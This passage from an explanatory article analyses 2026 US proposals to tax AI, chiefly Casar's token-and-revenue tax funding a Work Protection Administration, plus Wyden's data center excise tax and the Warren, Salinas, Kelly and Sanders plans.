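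"Workforce costs" also covers more than layoffs, since a business could save on labor by using a downloaded model to cut overtime or leave vacancies unfilled. Proving why the business installed the model would be about as hard as collecting McMorrow's fee for automating jobs.

### The larger of two charges

Each company would calculate its tax in two ways and pay the larger amount. The first is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens its models process, meaning the price an unrelated buyer would pay for them. If similar tokens sell for $5 per million, a million tokens would count as $5 even if the company gave them away in a free app. That is how PRIA describes the bill, but Casar's office refers to tokens that companies "sell", which might exclude free ones.

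For the second, the company would take what customers pay it for AI services, add certain transactions with affiliated companies, and multiply by 3%. If those transactions weren't counted, a conglomerate could hide its AI revenue by having its AI division supply the other divisions free. The developer xAI, for instance, is part of the rocket company SpaceX, so a model it supplied to SpaceX's other businesses might otherwise produce no taxable revenue.

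A company whose tokens are worth $12 billion a year and whose AI revenue, including that of affiliates, is $10 billion would face a token charge of $240 million and a revenue charge of $300 million. It would owe the larger amount, $300 million. The starting rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less. Above that, both rise by formulas in the bill. Neither Casar's office nor PRIA lists the rates the formulas produce, so the second row below uses invented rates, twice the starting ones, to show how the calculation would change.

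| Company | Token charge | Revenue charge | Tax due |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion of tokens, $10 billion of revenue, starting rates | 2%: $240 million | 3%: $300 million | $300 million |
| The same company at invented rates of 4% and 6% | 4%: $480 million | 6%: $600 million | $600 million |
| A free app with $9 billion of tokens and $1 billion of revenue, starting rates | 2%: $180 million | 3%: $30 million | $180 million |

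At the starting rates, the token charge exceeds the revenue charge only if a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its revenue. For the company in the first row, that threshold is $15 billion of tokens. A business that sells its tokens at the market price will have about as much revenue as token value, so it will pay on revenue. The token charge would matter mainly for companies that give AI away, perhaps to sell advertising, or that use it heavily in their own products. For other companies, H.R. 10044 is close to the 3% levy on revenue that Dario Amodei suggested in May 2025.

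Casar gave a different reason for having two charges. Companies might try "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token", he told the New York Times's DealBook newsletter, in an interview reposted as MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026). Under a flat charge per token, like Mark Cuban's, a company could halve its tax by making each token twice as long. This wouldn't reduce a tax set as a percentage of value, because customers would pay twice as much for a token that did twice the work. The revenue charge would still be useful if companies stopped billing by the token and sold subscriptions or finished tasks instead, because officials would then have to estimate the value of tokens that had no price.

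### The Work Protection Administration

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for the Work Protection Administration, a new agency in the Department of Labor. It shares its initials with the Works Progress Administration, which Franklin Roosevelt created in 1935 and which employed more than three million people at its peak. The original agency put most of its workers directly on the federal payroll, whereas the new one would award competitive grants to organizations that would do the hiring. States, cities, tribes, schools, colleges, unions and nonprofits could apply.

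PRIA lists 17 fields that the grants could support, including child care, health, housing, infrastructure, conservation and local news. Each job would have to be full-time, defined as at least 30 hours a week, and a human being would have to perform its main duties. It would also have to pay at least the applicable minimum wage and provide health insurance comparable to what federal employees get, along with at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could pay for training under an existing federal program.

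The sponsors published no estimate of how much the tax would raise. The tax falls on sales, so it could raise a lot if AI sells well by helping people work faster, even without replacing them. At 3%, sales of $500 billion would bring in $15 billion. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, said in the announcement that the tax "will raise little revenue" if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. That would be true only if AI sales were also low.

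If Silicon Valley is right about job losses, the fund might be much too small. In his American Prospect essay *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) set the goal of creating jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. If a job with benefits costs $80,000 a year, the $300 million from the company in the example would pay for 3,750 jobs. But if one worker in a hundred became unemployed, that would be more than 1.6 million people, and hiring them all would cost about $130 billion a year. Raising that much at 3% would take over $4 trillion in taxable AI sales, roughly an eighth of the country's annual output. The rising rates would help, but they would have to go far above 3%.

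The funding is also poorly suited to permanent, full-time jobs, which PRIA reports the agency would prioritize. The tax rates would fall again once unemployment did, and the fund would shrink unless AI sales had grown enough to compensate. A city that had used a grant to hire 200 child care workers might then have to pay them from other funds or dismiss them. Roosevelt's agency avoided this problem by offering temporary jobs, and he ordered it to close in December 1942, when the war had made workers scarce.

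### Casar's case for taxing AI directly

Casar, like Bill Gates, objects that an employer pays payroll tax on a worker but not on the machine that replaces her. His office describes the bill only as "helping to cancel out" this advantage, which is accurate. To cancel out the advantage fully in the earlier example, where a $20,000 AI service replaces a $60,000 employee, the tax rate would have to be about 23%.

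DealBook asked him about many economists' objection that taxing something businesses use is less efficient than taxing their profits. Suppose a clinic can pay $100 for an AI scheduling service that saves it $102. If the seller passes on a 3% tax, the service costs $103 and the clinic doesn't buy it. The clinic loses its $2 gain and the government collects nothing. A profits tax would take part of the $2 and leave the service worth buying.

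Casar had answered part of this in May, when he wrote that slowing the adoption of AI by big companies would be "a feature as much as a bug", because it would delay layoffs and give workers time to adapt. If the clinic's $102 comes from saving on a receptionist's wages, he would count the lost sale as a success. If it comes from fewer missed appointments, the tax makes the clinic poorer without protecting any workers. At a rate of 3%, few purchases will be this close to breaking even, so both the harm and the delay would be small.

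Casar opposes relying on a profits tax mostly because of timing. He wrote that employers may dismiss workers before AI companies show a profit, and that a tax on AI would already be collecting money by then. Ramzanali, who endorsed the bill, pointed out that the leading developers still have no profits to tax. Casar added in the interview that profits "could be related or unrelated to the A.I. itself", whereas the revenue from his tax would grow as companies used more AI.

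This argument is persuasive about AI developers' profits, but it leaves out their customers' profits. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI keeps most of the wages it saves, at least until competitors force it to cut prices, and if it is profitable, it owes corporate tax on those savings the same year. Congress could collect much of that gain by raising the corporate tax rate. Casar's tax is better at raising money specifically from AI. Whether that is worth doing depends on whether one thinks the AI industry in particular should pay for unemployment.

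Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, would instead tax income from capital more heavily. Zaretsky's *A Spending Punt, AI Taxes, And Audit Immunity* summarizes their argument that a narrow AI tax would do little about the country's broader fiscal problem. H.R. 10044 wouldn't really attempt to address that problem. When a worker loses her job to AI, Social Security loses the payroll tax on her wages. The AI tax wouldn't directly replace that money because all of its revenue would go to the jobs fund. Social Security would recover some of the loss only if she found another job, perhaps one the fund had paid for.

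Casar prefers public jobs to cash payments because, he told DealBook, "Americans want to contribute", and he called a small universal basic income "dystopic". He also compared relying on retraining to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". People who retrain still need an employer to hire them, so training alone doesn't help much when jobs are scarce everywhere. Public jobs would help then, but not everyone who loses work could take one. A 61-year-old bookkeeper with a bad back, for example, might benefit more from a check than from a grant to repair bridges.

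Casar was less convincing about China. Asked whether the US had to keep up, he replied that becoming more authoritarian, accepting serious security risks or suffering mass unemployment did not sound to him like leading the world. In the essay he had rejected a "race to the bottom" in which Chinese and American workers would both lose. He did not address either time how far a 3% charge would set back American developers, and pointing to the low starting rate would have been a better defense.

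Casar's strongest argument is probably for passing the tax before anyone knows whether it is necessary. He wrote that he would rather prepare for a job crisis that never comes than fail to prepare for one that does. The bill's timetable supports this, because the tax would apply only to transactions starting one year after enactment, and the new agency would then have to choose among applications. If Congress waited for mass unemployment before passing the bill, the first jobs might be two years away.

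### What changed between May and August

Casar's May proposal was partly a compute tax in the strict sense. He wanted to measure both the number of tokens and the computing power used to train and run models, so that companies couldn't avoid the tax by manipulating token counts. The August bill replaced computing power with revenue as the second measure. A company that spent a year and several billion dollars training a model before selling anything could have been taxed under the May proposal, but under the bill it would apparently owe little or nothing until it had customers.

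He had also wanted a higher rate on AI used by big corporations than on AI used by individuals, but the bill's summaries describe the same two rates for both. At 3%, the tax would be 60 cents on a $20 monthly subscription and $600,000 on a $20 million corporate contract. Using the same rates is simpler because the seller doesn't have to work out whether a customer is a corporation or a person, but it also taxes hobbyists who have never laid anyone off.

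The method for changing the rate is also different. In May, Casar's model was the Universal Service Fund, which collects money from telephone companies to subsidize service for low-income households, among other things. Each quarter, regulators estimate how much the fund needs and set the fee to raise that amount. A jobs program run this way would first decide the number of jobs, then set the tax to pay for them. Under H.R. 10044, the tax rate instead depends on unemployment, and the agency creates as many jobs as it can pay for with the revenue that rate raises from AI sales.

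Casar may have been wise to drop the telephone model. The Universal Service fee rose from about 6% of companies' interstate and international revenue in 2000 to more than 35% in 2025, largely because that revenue shrank while the fund's costs didn't. A fixed formula lets AI companies predict their tax from the unemployment figures, but it doesn't guarantee enough money for the jobs Casar promised.

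### Unemployment as a trigger

According to PRIA, the bill's 5% threshold refers to U-4, a broader measure than the headline unemployment rate that newspapers usually report. U-4 also counts "discouraged workers", people who want a job and have looked for one in the past year but have given up because they believe there is none for them. It is usually 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points above the headline rate, so the tax would start to rise when headline unemployment reached about 4.8%, not far above the 4.4% of February 2026.

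U-4 is a sensible choice for a tax concerned with automation. If AI took over most bookkeeping, some bookkeepers would stop applying for jobs, and the headline unemployment rate would fall because it no longer counted them. U-4 would still include them for up to a year after their last search. The bill also uses a specific statistic and threshold, which Bores's AI dividend lacked.

But U-4 doesn't measure why people are out of work. Casar told DealBook that the tax "ramps up if A.I. starts to cause significant job loss", though the formula would also raise it when jobs are lost for other reasons. Headline unemployment stayed above 5% for more than seven years after the spring of 2008, following a housing crash and a banking crisis, and it passed 14% in April 2020 because of the pandemic. Had the tax existed, AI companies would have faced the higher rates both times. The Treasury could suspend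 or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which might have covered the pandemic, but an ordinary recession would hardly qualify.

The timing would be bad for the companies because their customers cut spending in a recession. Since the tax falls on revenue, a developer that was already losing money could owe more as its losses grew. The cause of a recession matters much less to unemployed people. A roofer who loses his job in a housing crash needs work as much as a translator who loses hers to a chatbot, and economists have long favored public spending that rises in recessions. But it is difficult to explain why AI companies in particular should pay to employ the roofer.

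AI could also do a lot of harm to workers without raising the tax, because the rate depends only on U-4. A translator who keeps her clients but has to accept half the fee still counts as employed, as does a laid-off programmer who takes a job in a warehouse. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, from fiscal 2027 to 2031, for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study these effects, including lower pay, shorter hours and more temporary work, but the findings would not change the tax rate.

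Choi and Connell propose a trigger that would, at least on paper, deal with the recession problem. In the abstract excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation* (2026), they suggest a national sales tax on AI use, with a rate that an independent labor-market body would tie to "AI-induced unemployment" or changes in real wages. The rate could be negative, so the government would tax automation when real wages fell and subsidize it when they rose. They argue that people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up should both be willing to commit to the rule before they know what AI will do to wages.

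Their independent body would have to turn disputed evidence into a tax rate, and would face a dispute every time it met. In early 2026 the Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes an AI excise tax, cited work by the Budget Lab at Yale and called the case that AI is the main cause of slower entry-level hiring "weak". Within months Goldman Sachs had found that AI was slowing job growth, though the effect was small enough that the two claims aren't strictly contradictory. Tying the rate to real wages would avoid deciding which layoffs AI had caused, but real wages also fall for other reasons, such as a jump in oil prices. Casar's trigger is cruder, but the government already publishes the figure it uses every month, and AI companies would have little room to argue about it.

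### Progress in the House

The House sent the bill to the Committee on Education and Workforce and to Ways and Means, which handles taxes. Republicans held the House majority and chaired both committees. Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, became the third cosponsor on 20 August. PRIA lists no later cosponsors and no recorded vote. That leaves the bill with four supporters among more than 200 House Democrats, a small minority even of Casar's own caucus.

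The bill had more backing outside Congress. The American Federation of Teachers and AFSCME, the largest union of state and local government employees, endorsed it. Both unions have an interest in its grants, which would pay for hiring teachers and city workers. The progressive groups Groundwork Action and Demand Progress Action also endorsed the bill, and Gene Sperling, the chief White House economic adviser to Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, joined the press call that launched it. Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the AI taxes then before Congress, and neither responded. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Casar would have to introduce it again.

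## What other AI taxes did Democrats propose?

Greg Casar proposed taxing tokens in the House, but Senate Democrats mostly chose other targets, such as data centers, their electricity or the shares of AI companies. By early August roughly half a dozen Democratic approaches to AI were competing, according to NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*, and some of them involved no tax. Four Democratic senators and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, proposed new taxes.

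| Senator | What the tax would fall on | Where the money would go | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron Wyden, Oregon | Data center operators' revenue | Help for displaced workers | White paper in August, draft bill in October |
| Elizabeth Warren, Massachusetts | Energy used by data centers | Health care, jobs, education | Magazine essay in May |
| Brian Schatz, Hawaii | AI companies' revenue | Retraining, income support, public jobs | Draft in March |
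| Mark Kelly, Arizona | Digital advertising revenue, AI use and "excess profits" | Job programs, higher unemployment benefits | Bill introduced in September |
| Bernie Sanders, Vermont | Shares in AI companies | Payments to the public, social programs | Bill introduced in June |

### Wyden's tax on data center revenue

Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which handles taxes, and would be in line to chair it if his party held the majority. On 6 August, the day Casar introduced his bill, Wyden released a five-page white paper by the committee's Democratic staff. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* would deny new data centers several federal tax breaks and charge data center operators an excise tax on gross receipts (revenue before costs) at "a low single-digit rate".

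They argue that the companies behind the construction boom can afford it. The largest companies were on track to spend about $700 billion on data centers in 2026, and construction had quadrupled in four years. The new buildings were raising energy prices, straining water supplies and taking up land and skilled labor, often to support technology that may put people out of work. Bill Gates and Casar both count slower automation as a benefit of their taxes, but Wyden doesn't want to slow construction or automation, and his staff promise that his tax "will not end data center development".

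Wyden's proposed data center tax comes closer to taxing compute than a token tax does, because it would cover the chip time that AI companies rent for training. But it would also apply to data centers that store family photographs or process card payments, because the staff's definition covers digital information in general.

Internet infrastructure would be exempt, as would a small data center that a company owns to serve its own workforce, provided that the company doesn't sell AI or cloud services. Small local operators would also be exempt unless they sell to a "hyperscaler", one of the few companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that run data centers on the largest scale.

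All but the largest operators would also get a reduction for older equipment. In the staff's example, a data center with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would owe 20% less, because a fifth of its assets predate 2024. This reduction would shrink fairly quickly because operators replace servers every five or six years. By about 2030, most of the machines in an old data center will be new.

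Companies that use their own data centers are harder to tax. Google doesn't bill itself for running its Gemini models, so that work produces no separate revenue for the data center. For the largest operators, perhaps those with more than $25 billion of data center assets, the staff would estimate a minimum revenue by adding up part of the price of the buildings and equipment, the year's rent, wages and electricity, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The company would owe tax on this minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

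If one of these data centers had $600 million a year in countable costs and the government set the margin at 20%, the minimum taxable amount would be $720 million. A 3% tax would then be $21.6 million a year, even if the data center had no outside customers. A similar rule would apply when a single very large customer uses more than half of a building someone else owns, so a hyperscaler couldn't avoid the minimum by renting.

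As of August, the plan would tax data centers in space on their services to US customers, but the staff had left open how to treat foreign data centers that serve Americans.

### From the white paper to the October bills

On 23 October, eleven days before the election, Wyden released two draft bills, one on taxes and one on help for workers. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the tax bill kept the excise tax and added research and development credits to the tax breaks that data centers would lose. The August plan would also have ended the favorable treatment of data center rents for real estate investment trusts. The announcement doesn't mention these trusts, but it introduces its list of tax breaks with "such as", so Wyden may not have dropped that part. It also doesn't give the excise tax rate.

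By October, Wyden had also decided how to spend the money. In June, an aide told Roll Call that Wyden was interested in taxing technology companies to pay for a "wage-security program" for people who lose their jobs to AI. In August, his staff were still asking the public how to use the revenue, although his priority was to help people AI had harmed. The October announcement described the excise tax as a way to fund worker assistance, and the second bill specified the assistance.

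That bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, which now vary widely between states. It would also create a "jobseeker's allowance" for people the ordinary system leaves out, such as gig workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with the usual maximum of 26, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). Unemployment has reached that threshold only twice since the early 1980s, after the 2008 banking crisis and at the start of the pandemic.

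If AI put 1% of workers out of a job, unemployment would still be well below 8.5%. Those workers would depend more on the bill's other new program, Transition Wages, which would support people displaced by technological change while they retrain. Blake says this support would last up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites a report that income support could last two years. Paying a million people $500 a week for 26 weeks would cost $13 billion. At a 3% rate, the excise tax would raise that much from about $433 billion of taxable data center revenue.

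Officials would have to decide who qualifies for Transition Wages. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a similar US program for people who lost their jobs to imports, the Labor Department first had to certify that trade was to blame. Blaming a particular layoff on AI would often be harder because customs records track imports but not companies' use of AI software. The jobseeker's allowance and the longer ordinary benefits would avoid this problem, since a laid-off worker wouldn't have to prove what had replaced her.

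### The case against a tax on revenue

Most of Wyden's critics objected to his taxing revenue instead of profit. A company owes a revenue tax even when it loses money, and a company with a low profit margin loses a larger share of its profit than one with a high margin. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a Tax Foundation analysis by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, points out that a 4% tax on receipts could take 40% of the profit of a company with a 10% margin and 200% of the profit of a company with a 2% margin.

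Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, gave a more detailed example for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He used a model of a stand-alone data center that costs $1 billion and has $220 million in annual revenue and a pre-tax profit of $33 million, a 15% margin. A 3% tax on revenue would cost it $6.6 million, or 20% of its profit. Federal, state and local taxes already take 24% of the profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and 80% in Santa Clara County, California, mostly through taxes on property and electricity. Wyden's tax would raise those totals to 44% and 100%. If the margin were only 10%, taxes would exceed profit in four of the 12 places in the model.

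The arithmetic is right, but several assumptions probably make the result look worse than it would be. Wyden's staff never proposed 3%; that is Michel's reading of "low single-digit". At 1%, the tax would take less than 7% of the profit, and the Santa Clara total would be about 87%. Michel also seems to assume that the operator couldn't deduct the new tax, though businesses usually can deduct excise taxes. Allowing the deduction at the 21% federal rate would lower the Santa Clara total from 100% to about 96%, which is still very high.

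The exemptions matter more. Michel's figures are for an established data center, and the model company is far too small to be among the largest operators. If half of its assets predated 2024, it would owe half the tax, and the Santa Clara total would be 90%. It might owe nothing if the final law treated it as a small local operator, but the staff haven't defined "small", and a billion dollars may be too much to qualify.

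The operator could also raise its prices by about 3%, which would protect its entire $33 million profit. The staff think demand for data centers is overwhelming, and if they are right, many customers would pay the increase. But then the tax would reach people who use online services, which was another common complaint. In *Top Senate Dem's new tax idea gets torched*, Schmad (2026) reported for Fox News that critics were calling it a "national internet tax" that could affect nearly every American.

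These two objections weaken each other, because the more of the tax operators pass on to customers through higher internet prices, the less it cuts into their own profits. Operators and customers would probably split the cost.

The label "internet tax" is exaggerated but has some basis. The staff would exempt internet infrastructure but don't define it, as Lautz and colleagues note. Cables and exchange points would presumably be exempt, but the rented servers behind an online shop probably wouldn't be, even if the shop never used AI. A shop that spends $200 a month on hosting would pay at most $6 more a month if its supplier passed on a 3% tax in full. Wyden could answer most of this objection by limiting the tax to AI work, but operators would then have to separate AI from their servers' other work.

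Wyden's exemptions don't fully answer Michel's point about fairness. The staff expect the tax to fall mainly on the hyperscalers, which can afford it. But if these are the most profitable companies in the business, a revenue tax would take a smaller share of their profit than of other taxed companies' profit. The smallest rivals would be exempt, but "neo-clouds", younger companies that borrow heavily to buy chips and rent them out, could be far too large for the small-operator exemption and still have little or no profit.

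Both think tanks also argue that the ordinary income tax will collect a share of AI profits once companies earn them. Ramzanali gives reasons to doubt that it is doing so yet, citing effective federal tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, against the official 21%. AI developers usually owe little tax because they have no profits, but these four companies are very profitable. One reason for their low rates is that companies can deduct the cost of new equipment immediately. This leaves fewer deductions for later years, but a company that buys more equipment each year can keep postponing much of the tax.

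I find no comparable answer in the white paper to the objection about foreign competition.

The staff concede that data centers abroad need "further consideration" and suggest that the US lead in infrastructure, along with barriers other than tax, may keep the work in the country. Lautz and colleagues worry that construction would move overseas and take other AI investment with it. A 3% tax is small compared with differences in power prices or in the wait for a grid connection, so a mass departure seems unlikely. But models can be trained far from customers, and the tax would give a company choosing between otherwise similar sites a reason to prefer the foreign one.

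Wyden also had critics on the left. Mitch Jones of the advocacy group Food & Water Action told NOTUS that new taxes alone would be "completely inadequate" to deal with the environmental and energy concerns behind most local opposition. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, instead applauded Wyden's leadership in holding the industry accountable.

### Taking away a tax break

Ending a special tax break can cost a company as much as a new tax, but it is easier to defend to voters. It makes the company pay what other businesses already pay, while a new tax singles out an activity for an extra charge.

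Texas exempts qualifying data centers from the 6.25% state sales tax that most businesses pay when they buy computers. On $1 billion of servers, that saves $62.5 million. The Texas Tribune reported that the exemption would cost the state $3.2 billion over two years. Lawmakers created it in 2013, when data centers were smaller, and expanded it two years later.

Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor of Texas, blamed the state's tax incentives for a "gold rush" in data centers and attacked Governor Greg Abbott for taking donations from people with ties to the industry. She called for a temporary ban on new data centers, union labor and more local control, but the Tribune's account of her plan contains no new tax on AI. James Talarico, the party's candidate for the US Senate, explicitly promised to repeal the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, though a US senator has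 no vote on state taxes. Abbott, a Republican, had already called for repeal, so Hinojosa argued mostly about why he hadn't done it sooner.

In Arizona, Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat seeking re-election, proposed ending the sales tax exemption for data centers and charging them a new fee for the water they use. The fee is aimed at a scarce resource in a desert state and has little to do with AI taking jobs.

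Wyden's plan to deny data centers some federal tax breaks is harder to classify. Bonus depreciation, the rule that lets a business deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year, is also open to factories, farms and restaurants. Wyden's staff call it an incentive that data centers no longer need. Roundtable Weekly, the newsletter of a real estate lobbying group, calls the proposed exclusions "discriminatory tax penalties" because they would deny data centers rules that apply broadly to other investments. The lobbyists have a point about the label, because a data center that can't deduct its equipment at once pays extra if every other business can.

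Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, whose seat was on the ballot in November, introduced a bill in July that would raise revenue solely by denying bonus depreciation for property in data centers that devote at least 20% of their use to AI, unless the building meets a high environmental standard. Lautz and colleagues estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, before counting any effect on the economy.

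Almost all of that money would arrive early. The government would collect an extra $6.9 billion in 2027 but only $0.6 billion in 2033, and by 2036 it would be collecting $1.1 billion less than under current law. The revenue falls because companies would still deduct the full cost of their equipment, only more slowly. Warner's bill could help pay for a retraining program in the next few years, but it would be a poor way to fund one permanently, whereas Wyden's excise tax would keep raising money as long as data centers had customers.

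Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, Michel's employer, is closer to the Democrats on subsidies than on taxes. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Lincicome predicted data centers "will be built without all the subsidies" and recommended ending those subsidies. Lincicome was writing about state and local incentives as well as federal ones, so he and Wyden might disagree about which tax breaks count as subsidies.

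Aton (2026) reported in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* that Democratic negotiators agreed in June on a state budget that adds a capped tax on the electricity data centers use and keeps their sales tax exemption. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the electricity tax the first of its kind in the country. The exemption, which covers the servers that operators buy, had divided the leaders of the state's two chambers for months. It was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*.

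### Taxing the electricity

A month earlier, Elizabeth Warren had proposed a federal tax on the energy that data centers use, in an essay for Time. Like Gates, she argued that the tax code discourages hiring and encourages companies to invest in technology instead, according to the Miami Herald. Particle.news' *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections* reports that she called for a "reasonable" excise tax, with the largest operators paying the most. She gave no rate, and NOTUS described the plan three months later as "light on specifics".

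In August, Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill to charge data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. She appears to have acted independently of Warren. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what US data centers used in 2023, so her estimate is probably too low for the years ahead.

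A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock would owe about $8.8 million a year under Salinas's bill. That is minor compared with the several billion dollars it costs to build the facility and equip it with AI chips. The tax would hardly change an employer's choice between a worker and a chatbot, but it would give data center operators slightly more reason to buy efficient chips.

The energy tax would also pay for little of what Warren wants. She wrote that taxing AI could help build a country with health care as a human right, a good job for everyone and education for more than just the wealthy. To raise even $100 billion a year from 176 billion kilowatt-hours, the government would have to charge 57 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the price of the electricity itself. Her essay also proposed a wealth tax and a minimum tax on corporations, which would have to supply nearly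 all the money.

Rep. Andrea Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026) has more modest aims, which have little to do with employment. It would spend the revenue on public lands, affordable housing, infrastructure and hazardous waste cleanup, with a fifth going to the federal fund that cleans up toxic sites. These uses fit a tax based on electricity use reasonably well, because the amount of electricity a data center uses is related to the burden it puts on its neighbors and only distantly related to how many people lose their jobs.

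Salinas's energy tax has one practical advantage over Wyden's tax. When a company runs its own AI in its own data center, there is no sale to tax, so Wyden's tax needs a formula to estimate what the company might have charged. The government could calculate Salinas's tax from the company's electricity meter.

### Taxing AI companies' sales and profits

Brian Schatz was among the first senators to plan a tax on AI companies themselves. In early March, two months before the Wall Street Journal's article, his office described a draft bill with a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on their revenue, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). "Progressive" means the rate would rise with a company's revenue, and "non-deductible" means the company couldn't subtract the tax from its taxable profit. A deductible tax of $100 costs a profitable company $79 after the saving on its corporate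 tax, while a non-deductible one costs the full $100. The distinction makes no immediate difference to a developer that is losing money.

Schatz would have spent the revenue on retraining, with income support and health coverage during it, and on helping state and local governments hire workers who had lost their jobs. He planned a second bill that would start an automatic federal response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. Requiring two quarters would prevent a single bad month from starting the response, but it would make people wait at least six months for help.

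Schatz's tax probably never got beyond a draft. Bloomberg Government reported on 18 May that nobody had formally introduced an AI tax bill. NOTUS and Leddy each compared the rival plans in August, and neither included Schatz's. He could still have introduced it, but it would be odd for both to omit a bill from a senior senator.

Mark Kelly went further with his Make AI Work for Americans Act, which he introduced on 24 September. It would impose three new taxes on the largest technology companies, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). They would fall on digital advertising revenue, AI use (measured by the data that AI systems generate) and AI companies' "excess profits". The tax on AI use is close to Casar's token tax, though his would also count the tokens that a model reads.

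Kelly's three taxes would collect money from companies at different stages. OpenAI and Anthropic have no profits, but they would owe the tax on AI use now and the excess profits tax later if they became highly profitable. The advertising tax would raise money from Google and Meta immediately, but it is the hardest of the three to defend as an AI tax because both companies sold enormous amounts of advertising long before the AI boom.

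The revenue from Kelly's taxes would go into an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and pay it back over time. Alex Bores's AI dividend had no such reserve. Kelly would spend the fund on small businesses, paid training for jobs that depend on human judgment or physical presence, and unemployment benefits that replace at least 75% of a worker's wages for 26 weeks. His office didn't give Roll Call an estimate of how much the taxes would raise each year.

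Senator Mark Kelly had no co-sponsors when he introduced his bill, but it had prominent supporters. Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements, includes statements from the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, and from former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The teachers' union had already endorsed Casar's bill. Unions that want money for retraining and public jobs have no particular reason to choose between two taxes that might provide it.

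### Half of the shares

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, collected in stock instead of cash. A company with 100 million shares could pay it by issuing another 100 million to the public fund, which would then own half the company.

Sanders has warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs (Fortune, 2026). If that happened, wages would shrink and much of the money would go to the AI companies' owners, so he wants the public to be an owner. ITEP, a left-leaning tax research group, treats acquiring a public stake as a separate aim from sharing income more fairly or addressing specific harms. Owning half the shares would give the public half of any rise in the companies' value, which a token tax would not.

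The bill defines the public's stake precisely but is much vaguer about how the money would be spent. Sanders would use it to pay dividends to the public and support education, health care and housing, but according to Leddy it could also be distributed "in such manner as Congress may provide". There might not be much to distribute for some time. As long as the leading developers paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to send anyone a check, which would reduce the public's stake.

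The shares would come with votes. A shareholder with half the votes can block a decision but not impose one alone, though it usually gets its way when the others are divided. Abdul El-Sayed's version would ensure control by adding a majority of board seats.

Sanders also supports a halt to data center construction until the government puts safeguards on AI. That fits awkwardly with his fund, because the public's half of the companies would be worth less if they couldn't build. He could reasonably reply that he cares more about safety than the share price, but a government that relied on AI dividends to pay for health care might find it harder to stop the companies from building. Wyden's tax would create a similar temptation on a much smaller scale.

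No senator had co-sponsored Sanders's bill by late September, a poor result even for an ambitious proposal. This suggests that Democrats who wanted to tax AI companies were not ready to support a 50% public stake in them.

### The party's position

In late September Roll Call reported that Democrats had "yet to coalesce around a single plan" on AI safety or its economic effects. Their proposals differed on whether the government should slow data center construction, whether AI companies or data center operators should pay, and whether the money should go to workers, local communities or everyone. The party normally writes its national platform for presidential elections, and it adopted the 2024 platform before Dario Amodei gave the token tax its first prominent backing.

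Wyden's plan was the closest to official among the Senate plans because the Democratic staff of the tax-writing committee drafted it, but a staff white paper doesn't commit the party's other senators to anything. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Warren, and Michael Bennet of Colorado co-sponsored Wyden's October bill on unemployment benefits. The Senate Finance Committee announcement lists no co-sponsors for the tax meant to pay for it.

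## Where did Republicans and smaller parties stand?

Republicans mostly opposed taxing AI or ignored the idea, and no Republican in Congress appears to have sponsored a token or compute tax before the election. They were much less united about the tax breaks that states give data centers. Several wanted to end them, and Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio proposed a new federal tax to cancel out their value.

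### Growth, jobs and China

Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, made the main Republican argument in June. He told Roll Call that AI was producing economic growth "at a pace that we've never seen before". "If you start to tax it, you slow it down," he said, arguing that AI development would then move abroad or advance faster in other countries. He wanted decisions about the technology to be made in the US rather than in China.

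Rounds and Greg Casar agree that a tax would slow AI down. Rounds worries that American companies would develop models more slowly, while Casar wants employers to take longer to replace people with AI.

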